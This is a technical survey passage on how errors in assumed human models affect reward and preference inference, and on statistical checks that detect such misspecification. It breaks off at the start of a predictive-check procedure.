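Kelly and colleagues report that researchers have theory for neural networks used for inference when the simulator is right, but no equivalent for when it is wrong. In their time-series example, the simulator produces series in which each value is correlated with the one before, with a strength θ between −1 and 1. The observed series had changing volatility but no such correlation, so the sensible answer was θ = 0. The simulated series have a variance of about 1 to 2, but the real process has one of about 0.0007, which no θ can match. Neural posterior estimation still did well, but a network that learned the likelihood instead led to a posterior at the edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict how either method will behave in such cases.

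### When small errors stay small

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct objective. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both concern the single set of reward parameters that makes the recorded actions most likely, rather than a posterior. The paper measures error in the human model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed action probabilities.

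The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any recorded data, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is far from the estimate. This error is at least about half the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards, so it can be arbitrarily large if candidate rewards can be arbitrarily far apart.

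To construct such a person, Hong and colleagues compute the estimate under the assumed model, then pick a true reward θ* far from it. The person behaves exactly as assumed under every reward except θ*. Under θ*, the person's probability density is higher than assumed in a tiny window around each recorded action, which makes the recorded actions the most likely ones. The windows are narrow enough to contain almost no probability, so the overall divergence stays tiny.

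In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and higher θ makes higher actions more rewarding. The only recorded action is 1, so the assumed model gives an estimate of θ near 1. The real person has a θ near 0 but overvalues a very narrow range of actions next to 1.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the actions that happen to be in the data. The person would also hardly ever produce such data, since nearly all of their actions fall outside the windows.

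For the encouraging result, they assume that a unique reward fits the data best, and that the real and assumed behaviour are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if one plots the log probability of any action against the reward parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

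The average is over data sets, and the divergence covers only the situations the person reaches under their true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

Under log-concavity, an action cannot become less likely and then more likely again as one reward rises. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

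The traveller with the preselected window seat satisfies both assumptions if the possible value differences lie between −1 and 1. The divergence is 0.12 and c is 0.105, so the bound is 2.3. The actual squared error is 1, which is within the bound, but the inferred preference still has the wrong sign. The bound is weaker for people with strong preferences, because their choices are nearly certain and the curve is almost flat. For example, with β = 1 and value differences of up to 4, 2/c is 113.

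Hong and colleagues also derived upper limits on the divergence for two common biases, a wrong belief about how the environment responds and too much weight on the near future. Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. With five possible actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second limit is 500. The theory therefore supports the claim that better human models help, but an analyst cannot use it to work out how good a model has to be.

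### Tests with simulated and human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small grids. An agent could head for a distant goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated people either underestimated this randomness or were short-sighted, while the assumed model was noisily optimal. In all three grids, a small divergence between real and assumed behaviour went with a small error in the inferred reward.

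The researchers found the same pattern in a lunar landing game, where the unknown was the landing pad's position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push the lander, and others had not finished learning the game.

They then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a single network to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the network's imitation as the true human behaviour and moved the assumed model towards it in steps, starting from a nearly optimal pilot. The error in the inferred landing position fell as the assumed model got closer to the imitation.

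This is encouraging, but the experiment moved the assumed model straight towards the right answer and did not test models that were equally close but wrong in other ways. Each task also had only one unknown number, which makes ambiguity between rewards much less of a problem.

Small errors in an estimate can ruin calibration. In the example with one number, if real people have s = 1.1, the estimate is about 10% too high. With a noise variance of 0.01, that error lowers coverage from 90% to 78%, and coverage falls further as more data are collected.

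### Objectives and irrationality from the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the human model and the objective cannot be learned together from behaviour without further assumptions. If they are right, replacing a wrong assumed model with a learned one still requires assumptions.

One model describes a person as a reward function R and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. Even an observer who knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation sees only the result of applying the planner to the reward. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

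The usual remedy for such ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
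- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and is perfectly irrational.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so a simplicity rule cannot distinguish a person's true reward from its opposite.

In the traveller example, suppose an analyst gives 90% probability to β = 3 and 10% to β = −3, which describes a traveller who usually takes the seat they like less. The analyst also considers each seat equally likely to be the better one. The traveller then takes the window on nearly every trip. A traveller with β = 3 who likes the window and one with β = −3 who likes the aisle would behave identically, so as trips accumulate, the posterior probability that this traveller prefers the window approaches 90%, a limit set entirely by the prior.

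Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture and support it with a mostly qualitative argument. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest.

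One objection is that people constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what counts as a reasonable wish or a typical mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

Later work has mostly accepted the need for assumptions. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues assume a human model and study how much its errors matter. The impossibility result covers only an observer who learns the planner and the reward from the same behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using other evidence. In the example with β = −3, asking the traveller which seat they like would help, provided the analyst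 can assume the answer is honest.

### Which errors are tolerable

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which mistakes in the three most common human models are harmless, assuming unlimited data. Its strict standard for harmlessness requires the inferred reward to rank all possible plans in the same order as the true reward, while its lenient standard requires only that both rewards have the same best plans.

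| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the strict standard | Errors tolerated under the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice model | A wrong β, even one that varies with the person's reward | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most frequent and no action is ruled out |
| People maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | A wrong weight on the bonus | No simple description |

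The Boltzmann model is therefore much more robust than the assumption of optimal behaviour. If preselecting the window seat had added only 0.2 to its value, the traveller would still have chosen the aisle more often, and the inferred favourite would have been right. Preselection added 1, so the traveller chose the worse seat more often.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2022.

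In that paper, the distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all plans in the same order, at 1 they rank them in the opposite order, and around 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. For the Boltzmann model, an error is tolerable up to a distance ε exactly when the real person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of their own. But if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed.

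Suppose a reward function contains a loan: entering a certain room gives 90 points, and the next step takes away 100. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, the loan is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so it doesn't affect behaviour. An algorithm that assumes this discount factor therefore cannot rule out such a loan in the person's reward. If the real discount factor is 0.91, the loan is worth −1 and changes which plans are good. A loan a thousand times larger would be worth −1,000 and could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

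This matters in practice because discount factors are hard to measure. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

They also proved that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. The simplest case is a traveller who hardly cares where they sit. With β = 1, a traveller who values the window seat 0.01 more than the other seat has a 50.25% chance of choosing it, and one who values it 0.01 less has a 49.75% chance. The behaviour is nearly the same, but the two rewards rank the seats in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1.

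These are all worst-case results. A single pair of rewards can break a guarantee, even if most rewards cause no trouble. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the problems. A Bayesian prior is a softer restriction, since it can make enormous loans very improbable without ruling them out. Where behaviour doesn't determine the reward, the inference then depends on the prior, so the prior has to be right about real people.

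### Why the results seem to conflict

Hong and colleagues found that reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, whereas Skalse and Abate found that no error in it is safe. Both can be true because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, which excludes hidden loans, and vary a single number in their grid experiments. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. They object that the assumption of a unique reward fails in most real problems and that Hong and colleagues did not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

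The two groups also measure distance differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between reward parameters, which puts the two travellers who hardly care where they sit very close together. Skalse and Abate compare only how rewards rank plans, ignoring the strength of preferences, which puts the same travellers as far apart as possible. Which measure is better depends on the use. A mistake about these travellers does each of them almost no harm, but a small difference in reward parameters can matter a lot if it reverses an important decision.

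A wrong β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis because they require only the right ranking with unlimited data. In the example with one number, a wrong response strength reduced coverage to 13%. An estimate of 2θ in that example has the right sign, so it would identify which kind of road each person prefers, but it gives a useless interval for how strong the preference is. With little data, a wrong β also distorts the probability of the ranking itself, as it did for the traveller who took the window seat once. A system that uses this probability to decide whether to ask a question therefore needs the correct β.

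## Experiments with deliberately wrong simulated people

Researchers can measure the effect of a wrong human model without real people if they use two simulated ones. Simulated person B produces the behaviour, and the inference method assumes simulated person A:

1. Draw an objective θ from the prior.
2. Run simulated person B with this θ to get the behaviour x.
3. Infer θ from x with the method that assumes simulated person A.
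4. Compare the result with the true θ.

Ordinary calibration tests use the same simulated person as both the actual person and the assumed one. If the two differ, the test can reveal misspecification as well as approximation error. A tester with several simulated people can try every combination and put the results in a table, with a row for each actual person and a column for each assumed one.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that they used simulated people because, to score an inference about real people, experimenters would first have to find out what those people want, and a wrong assumption about biases could mislead them at that step too. However, simulation covers only the errors that somebody thought to simulate.

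### People who are still learning

The Boltzmann model describes people who already know what they like, but someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may only be curious about it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an observer ignores the possibility that people are still learning what they like.

Their simulated people repeatedly chose one of four options. Each option paid 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the prior for each probability was uniform. The person saw the payoffs, but the observer saw only the choices and had to infer the four probabilities. There were five kinds of learner:

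- The greedy learner picks the option with the best record so far, except for one choice in ten, which is random.
- The win-stay, lose-shift learner repeats an option that has just paid and otherwise switches at random.
- The Thompson sampler chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the payoffs so far.
- The upper-credible-limit learner favours options that might turn out to be good, with some noise.
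- The Gittins learner follows the optimal plan for an endless game in which later payoffs count for less.

Chan and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo to compute the posterior after five choices, first assuming the correct learning strategy and then assuming that the person knows the best option and nearly always picks it. They scored each posterior by its log density at the true probabilities, a measure on which the prior scores 0.

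In a second experiment, neural networks were trained to help these people over 50 rounds. The person asked for an option, and the network decided which one to use. The last two columns of the table show how much the help changed the person's total payoff.

| Learner | Log density, learning modelled | Log density, learning ignored | Change in payoff, learning modelled | Change in payoff, learning ignored |
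|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampler | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, an observer who ignored learning had a posterior that scored worse than the prior. The paper describes this observer as overconfident. The score shows that the posterior moved probability away from the truth, but not whether the posterior was too narrow, in the wrong place, or both.

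Ignoring learning gave the worst posterior for the upper-credible-limit learner, but the network that ignored learning still helped this person. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the networks choose options without computing a posterior and had 50 rounds instead of five. Still, a tester who measured only payoffs would have missed the problem.

Chan and colleagues also paired each network with the learners it was not trained on. In 11 of these 20 pairings, the network's help lowered the learner's payoff. The network trained on the greedy learner was the safest. It helped every learner except the Gittins learner, which does so well alone that no network helped it.

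In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) asked the same question about tasks with many steps. Their grid had 25 squares, including a hole and two rewards of unknown size. Each of the 25 candidate reward functions had a prior probability of 4%. One simulated person followed a fixed Boltzmann policy, while another improved their estimates of action values after each attempt. After 181 attempts, an observer who mistook either person for the other gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%.

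Getting the details of learning wrong did much less harm. One parameter, between 0 and 1, determined how far ahead the learner looked for rewards when updating an action's value. When this parameter was actually 0.5, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

When the observer wrongly modelled a learner as having a fixed policy, its inferences were worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour became more consistent. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practise before recording their demonstrations.

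### Biased planners

Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated biased people by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation. Some overestimated their control over events or the chance of good outcomes. Others gave extra weight to losses, judged an experience by its best moment, or looked only a few steps ahead.

The experiments used 20 random environments with 64 candidate rewards each. Posteriors were computed exactly from up to 30 actions, so there was no approximation error. The score was log loss, the average negative log of the posterior probability of the true reward. Lower is better, and the prior scores log 64, or 4.16.

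Even when the observer knew the bias exactly, many settings of it made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. But with enough data, every bias except the extra weight on losses had at least one setting at which the observer learned more about the reward than it did from fully rational behaviour. When the observer instead assumed a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, the log loss rose by much more than the biases themselves had changed it. Chan, Critch and Dragan conclude that keeping the prior can be better than making this assumption.

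Suppose a simulated person plans at most four steps ahead in a grid with a small reward nearby and a large one more than four steps away. The person heads for the small reward because their planning doesn't reach the large one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice wrongly concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, although the person's route contains no information about it.

An observer who knows that a person is short-sighted can learn a lot about their reward from the way they act. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they valued speed, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the prior's 1.386. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, so the log loss fell to 0.690.

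The observer's model of the bias can be inexact and still help. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength worked better than assuming Boltzmann choice. So did confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and heavy discounting of the future. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that reward error usually falls as the human model improves.

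A few very bad posteriors can dominate the log loss, so it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose the posterior gives the true reward a probability of 50% for eight out of ten people and one in a billion for the other two. The average log loss is 4.7, which is worse than the prior's, even though the posterior is very useful for most people. Another posterior could get the same score by being moderately wrong about everyone.

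### Wrong beliefs about the available options

A choice reveals a preference only among the options the person considered, and an observer may be wrong about what those were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper pack. An observer who assumes that the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

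In one experiment, a simulated person showed a robot the best path from a limited list of paths through a grid with lava and a goal. The robot applied the Boltzmann formula with a different list to infer how much the person minded lava and long routes. The researchers tested 24 pairs of lists for each kind of mismatch.

The experiments compared the entropy of the robot's posterior with that of the posterior based on the correct list. The robot counted as overconfident if its posterior had lower entropy. The experiments also measured regret, the return lost by planning with the robot's posterior instead of the correct one. Regret can be negative because a wrong posterior sometimes leads to a better plan by luck.

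| Robot's list | Best path is on | Typical confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits some of the person's paths | Both lists | Too high | 0.04 |
| Adds paths the person did not have | Both lists | Too low | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Both lists | Too high | −0.001 |
| Adds paths the person did not have | Robot's list only | Too low | 0.23 |
| Omits some and adds others | Robot's list only | Mixed | 2.06 |

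The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the means depend on a minority of cases. The highest regret was 24.7. Such failures can happen when all of the person's options are bad. In one example, the person chose the path with slightly less lava, but on the robot's list this path was the longest and had the most lava. The robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes. To reduce this risk, Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots assume a long list of options, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than the person's choice.

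The first two rows mirror each other because, when the best path is on both lists, the person shows the same path whichever list they have. Swapping the lists therefore turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

The confidence results do not apply to every task. For example, a robot that wrongly believes the window seat was the only one left learns nothing about a traveller's preferences when the traveller takes it. Omitting an option makes this robot underconfident rather than overconfident.

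Entropy also measures only the width of a posterior. In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had considered other paths too. The robot's posterior was wider than the correct one, so the paper calls it underconfident. But it was also badly wrong about the reward, and the regret was 0.67. A posterior like this can have low coverage despite its width.

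### People who choose which feedback to give

A person who switches a robot off when they could correct its path probably thinks that no available correction is good enough. Jeon and colleagues modelled this choice between kinds of feedback using the Boltzmann formula with a separate choice sensitivity, β₀. They then varied the actual and the assumed β₀ between 0 and 10.

The largest errors occurred when the person chose the kind of feedback at random (β₀ = 0) but the robot treated the choice as meaningful. The robot's posterior was then far from the correct one, and its regret was high. When the actual β₀ was 2.5 or more, assuming the wrong value had little effect on the posterior.

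Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found a similar asymmetry for people who may be choosing their actions to teach the robot. They proved that when the person and the robot share a goal, interpreting actions literally is more robust to a wrong assumption about whether the person is teaching than interpreting them as teaching.

In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the correct β₀ did not give the lowest regret. They attribute this to the effect of β₀ on how often people give each kind of feedback. Their definition of regret may also contribute, because it averages over the posterior as if the robot drew one reward at random and acted on it, which can favour overconfidence.

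For example, suppose a traveller with a choice sensitivity of 1 takes the window seat. The correct posterior gives a 73% probability that they prefer the window. A robot that acts on a random draw from this posterior picks the traveller's favourite seat 61% of the time. A robot that acts the same way but wrongly assumes a sensitivity of 3 puts the probability at 95%, and it picks the favourite seat 71% of the time, so it scores better with a worse posterior.

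### Four corrupted kinds of feedback

The experiments so far either computed posteriors exactly or by sampling, or trained networks to act without computing a posterior. Baur and colleagues tested their amortized reward encoder, MAVRL, which learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. They corrupted each kind of feedback but left the network's assumptions unchanged:

- **Comparisons.** The simulated person had β = 0.01, while the network assumed β = 5. If one stretch of behaviour was better by one point per step, the person preferred it 50.2% of the time, but the network expected 99.3%.
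- **Demonstrations.** The actual β was 0.1 and the assumed one was 10, so a nearly random path looked like expert behaviour.
- **Ratings.** The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the value of each stretch before the person rated it.
- **Stops.** The person was 20 times less sensitive to mistakes than the network assumed. At a typical level of accumulated mistakes, the chance of a stop was about 10% per step instead of 86%.

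The researchers trained each network ten times on three small grids, then planned with the inferred reward and measured the return under the true reward. The table shows how much of its normal return each network kept. "Alone" means the network received only the corrupted kind of feedback, and "combined" means it received all four kinds.

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff grid, alone | Cliff grid, combined | Sparse grid, alone | Sparse grid, combined | Trap grid, alone | Trap grid, combined |
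|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 90% | 25% | 90% | 55% | 96% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 38% | 10% | 50% | 93% | 77% |
| Ratings | 72% | 100% | 51% | 100% | 59% | 105% |
| Stops | 35% | 100% | 22% | 90% | 100% | 105% |
| All four | – | 43% | – | 50% | – | 56% |

Combining feedback made the network much more robust to corrupted comparisons, ratings and stops, and it kept at least 90% of its normal return in all these cases. Baur and colleagues contrast this with learners trained on one kind of feedback, which kept as little as a tenth, but that figure comes from demonstrations. The lowest figure for learners trained only on comparisons, ratings or stops is 22%. The learners that kept 93% and 100% in the trap grid had little return to lose, because their normal return there was less than half of the best possible.

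Corrupted demonstrations were the exception. In the cliff and sparse grids, corrupting them alone harmed the combined learner about as much as corrupting all four kinds of feedback at once. One reason may be that the network saw only one demonstration per grid, compared with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. Random errors in many comparisons partly cancel, but there was no other demonstration to offset a random path. The network also treated each step of that path as almost certainly the best one.

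These averages can hide complete failures. In the sparse grid, the scores and their standard errors are consistent with each run scoring close to either 0 or 100. If so, the combined learner's 90% average with corrupted comparisons would mean that nine runs succeeded and one failed completely.

The corruptions mostly added noise, which is easier to tolerate than a consistent bias. The experiment did not test a short-sighted person, who would make similar mistakes in demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, so that each kind of feedback could reinforce the errors in the others.

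Baur and colleagues also compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo, but only on uncorrupted feedback. On the small grids, MAVRL took under 5 seconds and achieved comparable or better returns, while the sampler took about 155 seconds. Because they did not run the sampler on the corrupted feedback, readers cannot tell how much of the damage came from the wrong human model and how much from the network's approximation. They measured returns and the distance between inferred and true rewards, but not whether the intervals contained the true rewards.

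### How to measure calibration with the same design

To measure calibration, a tester would record how often 90% intervals contain the true value for each combination of actual and assumed person. No published study of reward inference appears to have done this. The experiment with five learners came closest, but it scored posterior densities. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a crossed design with modern networks, testing assistants in a house-building game for 100 episodes with each human model they had not trained on. It measured how well the assistants helped, not the quality of a posterior.

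The example with one number shows what such a table looks like for different values of s, the strength of the response, when the noise variance is 0.25. Each cell gives the coverage of the exact posterior's 90% intervals, then the average gain in log density over the prior.

| Actual s | Assumed s = 0.5 | Assumed s = 1 | Assumed s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90%, gain 0.35 | 69%, gain 0.00 | 38%, gain −3.52 |
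| 1 | 98%, gain 0.60 | 90%, gain 0.80 | 51%, gain −0.94 |
| 2 | 70%, gain −0.40 | 69%, gain 0.00 | 90%, gain 1.42 |

Overestimating the response is the more dangerous mistake here. If the actual s is 1, assuming 2 reduces coverage to 51%, while assuming 0.5 raises coverage to 98% by making the intervals too wide. But if the actual s is 2, assuming a weak response reduces coverage to 70%.

The table reports both coverage and gain because neither is enough on its own to judge an observer. A network that ignores behaviour and returns the prior would have 90% coverage but zero gain in every cell. An observer that assumes s = 1 when the actual value is 0.5 or 2 also has a gain of about zero, but its intervals contain the truth only 69% of the time.

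For a trained network, the tester should also compute the exact posterior's coverage where possible. If the exact posterior for the assumed person has 69% coverage in one cell and the network has 50%, the wrong human model accounts for the drop to 69% and the network's approximation error accounts for the further drop to 50%. The approximation error may be larger off the diagonal, where the actual and assumed person differ, because the behaviour there is unlike the network's training data.

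Neural posterior estimation would need little compute to produce such a table. With five simulated people, the tester would train five networks and simulate 1,000 test cases from each person, enough for all 25 cells. A reward encoder would need a new fit for every test case in every cell, or 25,000 fits. These would take about 32 hours at MAVRL's speed on the small grids, and about 45 days with the sampler.

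Some amortized methods would have to change before a tester could measure their coverage. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards, but the network returns a single estimate without an interval. They prove that it makes the best possible use of the behaviour, given unlimited data and certain conditions. One condition is that people behave the same way during training and use, so the proof covers only the diagonal of the table.

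The results also depend on which wrong simulated people the tester includes, and small studies of real behaviour can help with this choice. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three object-handling tasks. They tended to step in when the robot seemed to be progressing slowly, and their corrections were not optimal. Both findings contradict assumptions that researchers have built into simulated people. A simulated supervisor with these habits would make a more realistic test than one who gives random answers.

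## Checks that use a real person's behaviour

Real behaviour is much easier to collect than a reliable record of what people want. A tester can't use it to check whether a 90% interval contains the true objective, but can compare it with the behaviour of simulated people or with the behaviour that the inferred objective predicts. Real behaviour also shows where the network has to be accurate, since errors on behaviour that no real person produces do no harm.

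### Measuring how unusual a person is

A network is most likely to make errors on behaviour unlike its training data. Testers usually look for such behaviour by comparing the summary network's outputs for real and simulated people.

For one person, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m))

Here z is the list of the person's summaries, and m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the summaries of simulated people. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where simulated people hardly vary. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) computes this distance for 10,000 simulated data sets and flags a real data set if its distance is larger than 95% of the simulated distances. The check therefore also flags 5% of simulated people.

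For a group, testers can compare the whole distribution of summaries, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is 1 when two lists of summaries are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k between two real people + average k between two simulated people − 2 × average k between a real and a simulated person

If real and simulated people have the same distribution of summaries, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With the usual kernels, any difference between the distributions makes the MMD positive.

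Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, build a test on this measure. During training, they add a term to the loss that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution, so that unusual data are easier to recognise. To set the threshold, they simulate many groups of data sets, each the same size as the real group, and compute each group's MMD. A real group fails if its MMD exceeds 95% of these values.

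### Errors that the summaries leave out

In their simplest experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to infer the two coordinates of an unknown centre from 100 points scattered around it. They then changed the prior or the amount of scatter, or replaced some of the points with points from another distribution. A network with two summaries detected only the changes to the prior, while one with four summaries detected all three kinds of change.

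Two summaries are enough for the inference because the average position of the points contains all the information in the data about the centre when the amount of scatter is known. But that average hardly depends on the scatter. Doubling the variance of the points changes the variance of the average across data sets only from 1.01 to 1.02, so a network that keeps only the average discards the evidence that the simulator is wrong. The larger network probably kept some of that evidence because the extra loss term makes all four summaries vary, so the two spare ones had to describe something else about the points.

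However, when the scatter was wrong, the spare summaries took values that the rest of the network had not been trained on, and its estimates moved further from the exact posterior mean, while the smaller network's estimates stayed close to it. Schmitt and colleagues suggest more summaries for users who want to detect errors and fewer for those who want robust estimates. Even a good estimate of the centre can come with an interval that is too narrow. If the real variance of the points is 4 and the simulator assumes 1, the exact posterior's 90% intervals contain the true coordinate only 59% of the time, and a user of the smaller network would get no warning.

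Kühmichel and colleagues recommend using at least twice, and perhaps four times, as many summaries as unknown parameters. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) makes the general point that detecting misspecification can depend entirely on which summaries the analyst chooses. A summary network for preference inference that was trained on Boltzmann choosers may therefore keep how often someone picked each option but discard the order of the choices, which could have revealed that the person was still learning.

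### Tests on human decisions

Schmitt and colleagues also tested the drift-diffusion model, which describes quick decisions between two options. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. The five unknowns describe how fast the evidence builds up and how much of it the person requires, rather than what the person wants. The data were simulated, but 10% of the responses imitated real lapses, such as fast guesses by inattentive people and very slow responses by people whose minds had wandered.

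The table shows the median distance between the network's posterior and the posterior from a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run. It also shows the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the summaries of 100 contaminated data sets and the summaries of clean ones.

| Responses added | Distance from the reference posterior | MMD of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
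| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

The network's posterior was further from the reference posterior when the summaries were more unusual, so the MMD is a useful warning of approximation error. It does not measure how far either posterior was from the simulated person's true parameters, because both posteriors come from a model in which nobody's attention lapses.

A single record gives such a test little data. In a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, Schmitt and colleagues removed one component at a time and tried to detect the change. They detected it between 63% and 99.8% of the time with one time series, depending on the component, and almost always with five. The real series from Germany passed the test, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period, but a single real series is weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. The test can also miss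 small errors that stay below its threshold. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) reports such misses for a similar test when the contamination was mild.

Li and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis check to decisions from 15,000 people who took an online implicit association test. The network inferred the six unknowns of a drift-diffusion model. The check flagged 1,502 people, compared with about 750 expected if all of them had behaved like simulated people. In a similar test on 8,526 records of mice making perceptual decisions, it flagged 15%. Real participants were unusual more often than simulated ones, but these rates do not show how many of the inferred parameters were wrong, for either flagged or unflagged participants.

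### Detection rates in the example with one number

In the example with one number, the simulated person's behaviour is x = θ + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. Across simulated people, x has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12. A 5% check therefore flags anyone whose x is beyond ±2.19.

If real people respond twice as strongly (s = 2), their x has a standard deviation of 2.06, and the check flags 29% of them. If they respond half as strongly (s = 0.5), the standard deviation is 0.71 and the check flags 0.2%, far fewer than among simulated people. In both cases, the 90% intervals contain the true value only 69% of the time.

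The errors look different because people who respond weakly resemble simulated people with mild preferences. Someone who strongly prefers quiet roads but has s = 0.5 produces the same routes as a simulated person who slightly prefers them, and the training data contains many such simulated people.

When s = 2, the check is more useful than its detection rate of 29% suggests, because coverage is about 90% among the people it passes and 19% among those it flags. When s = 0.5, it passes almost everyone, and coverage among them is 69%.

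A tester with records from many people can also compare the spread of x with its spread in the simulations. The last two columns of the table show how often a variance test at the 5% level would reject the simulated person.

| Real people's s | Coverage of 90% intervals | Flagged, one person at a time | Variance test, 20 people | Variance test, 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.2% | 76% | over 99% |
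| 1 (simulated person is right) | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 17% | 65% | 94% |
| 2 | 69% | 29% | 97% | over 99% |

With 50 people, the test detects both bad cases almost every time. It also usually rejects the simulated person at s = 1.5, where two errors cancel and make average coverage correct. A failed test therefore indicates that the simulated population is wrong, but it doesn't show that the intervals are wrong.

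The variance test also depends on the prior being right. The variance of x is s² times the variance of people's preferences, plus 0.25. It is therefore 4.25 for people with s = 2 and the assumed preferences, and also for people with s = 1 whose preferences have twice the assumed standard deviation. For someone with x = 3, the correct posterior mean is 1.4 in the first population and 2.8 in the second. Which population the person belongs to cannot be determined from any amount of this kind of data.

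### Predicting behaviour from the inferred objective

A predictive check starts from what the network inferred about this particular person:

1. Draw an objective θ from the network's posterior.
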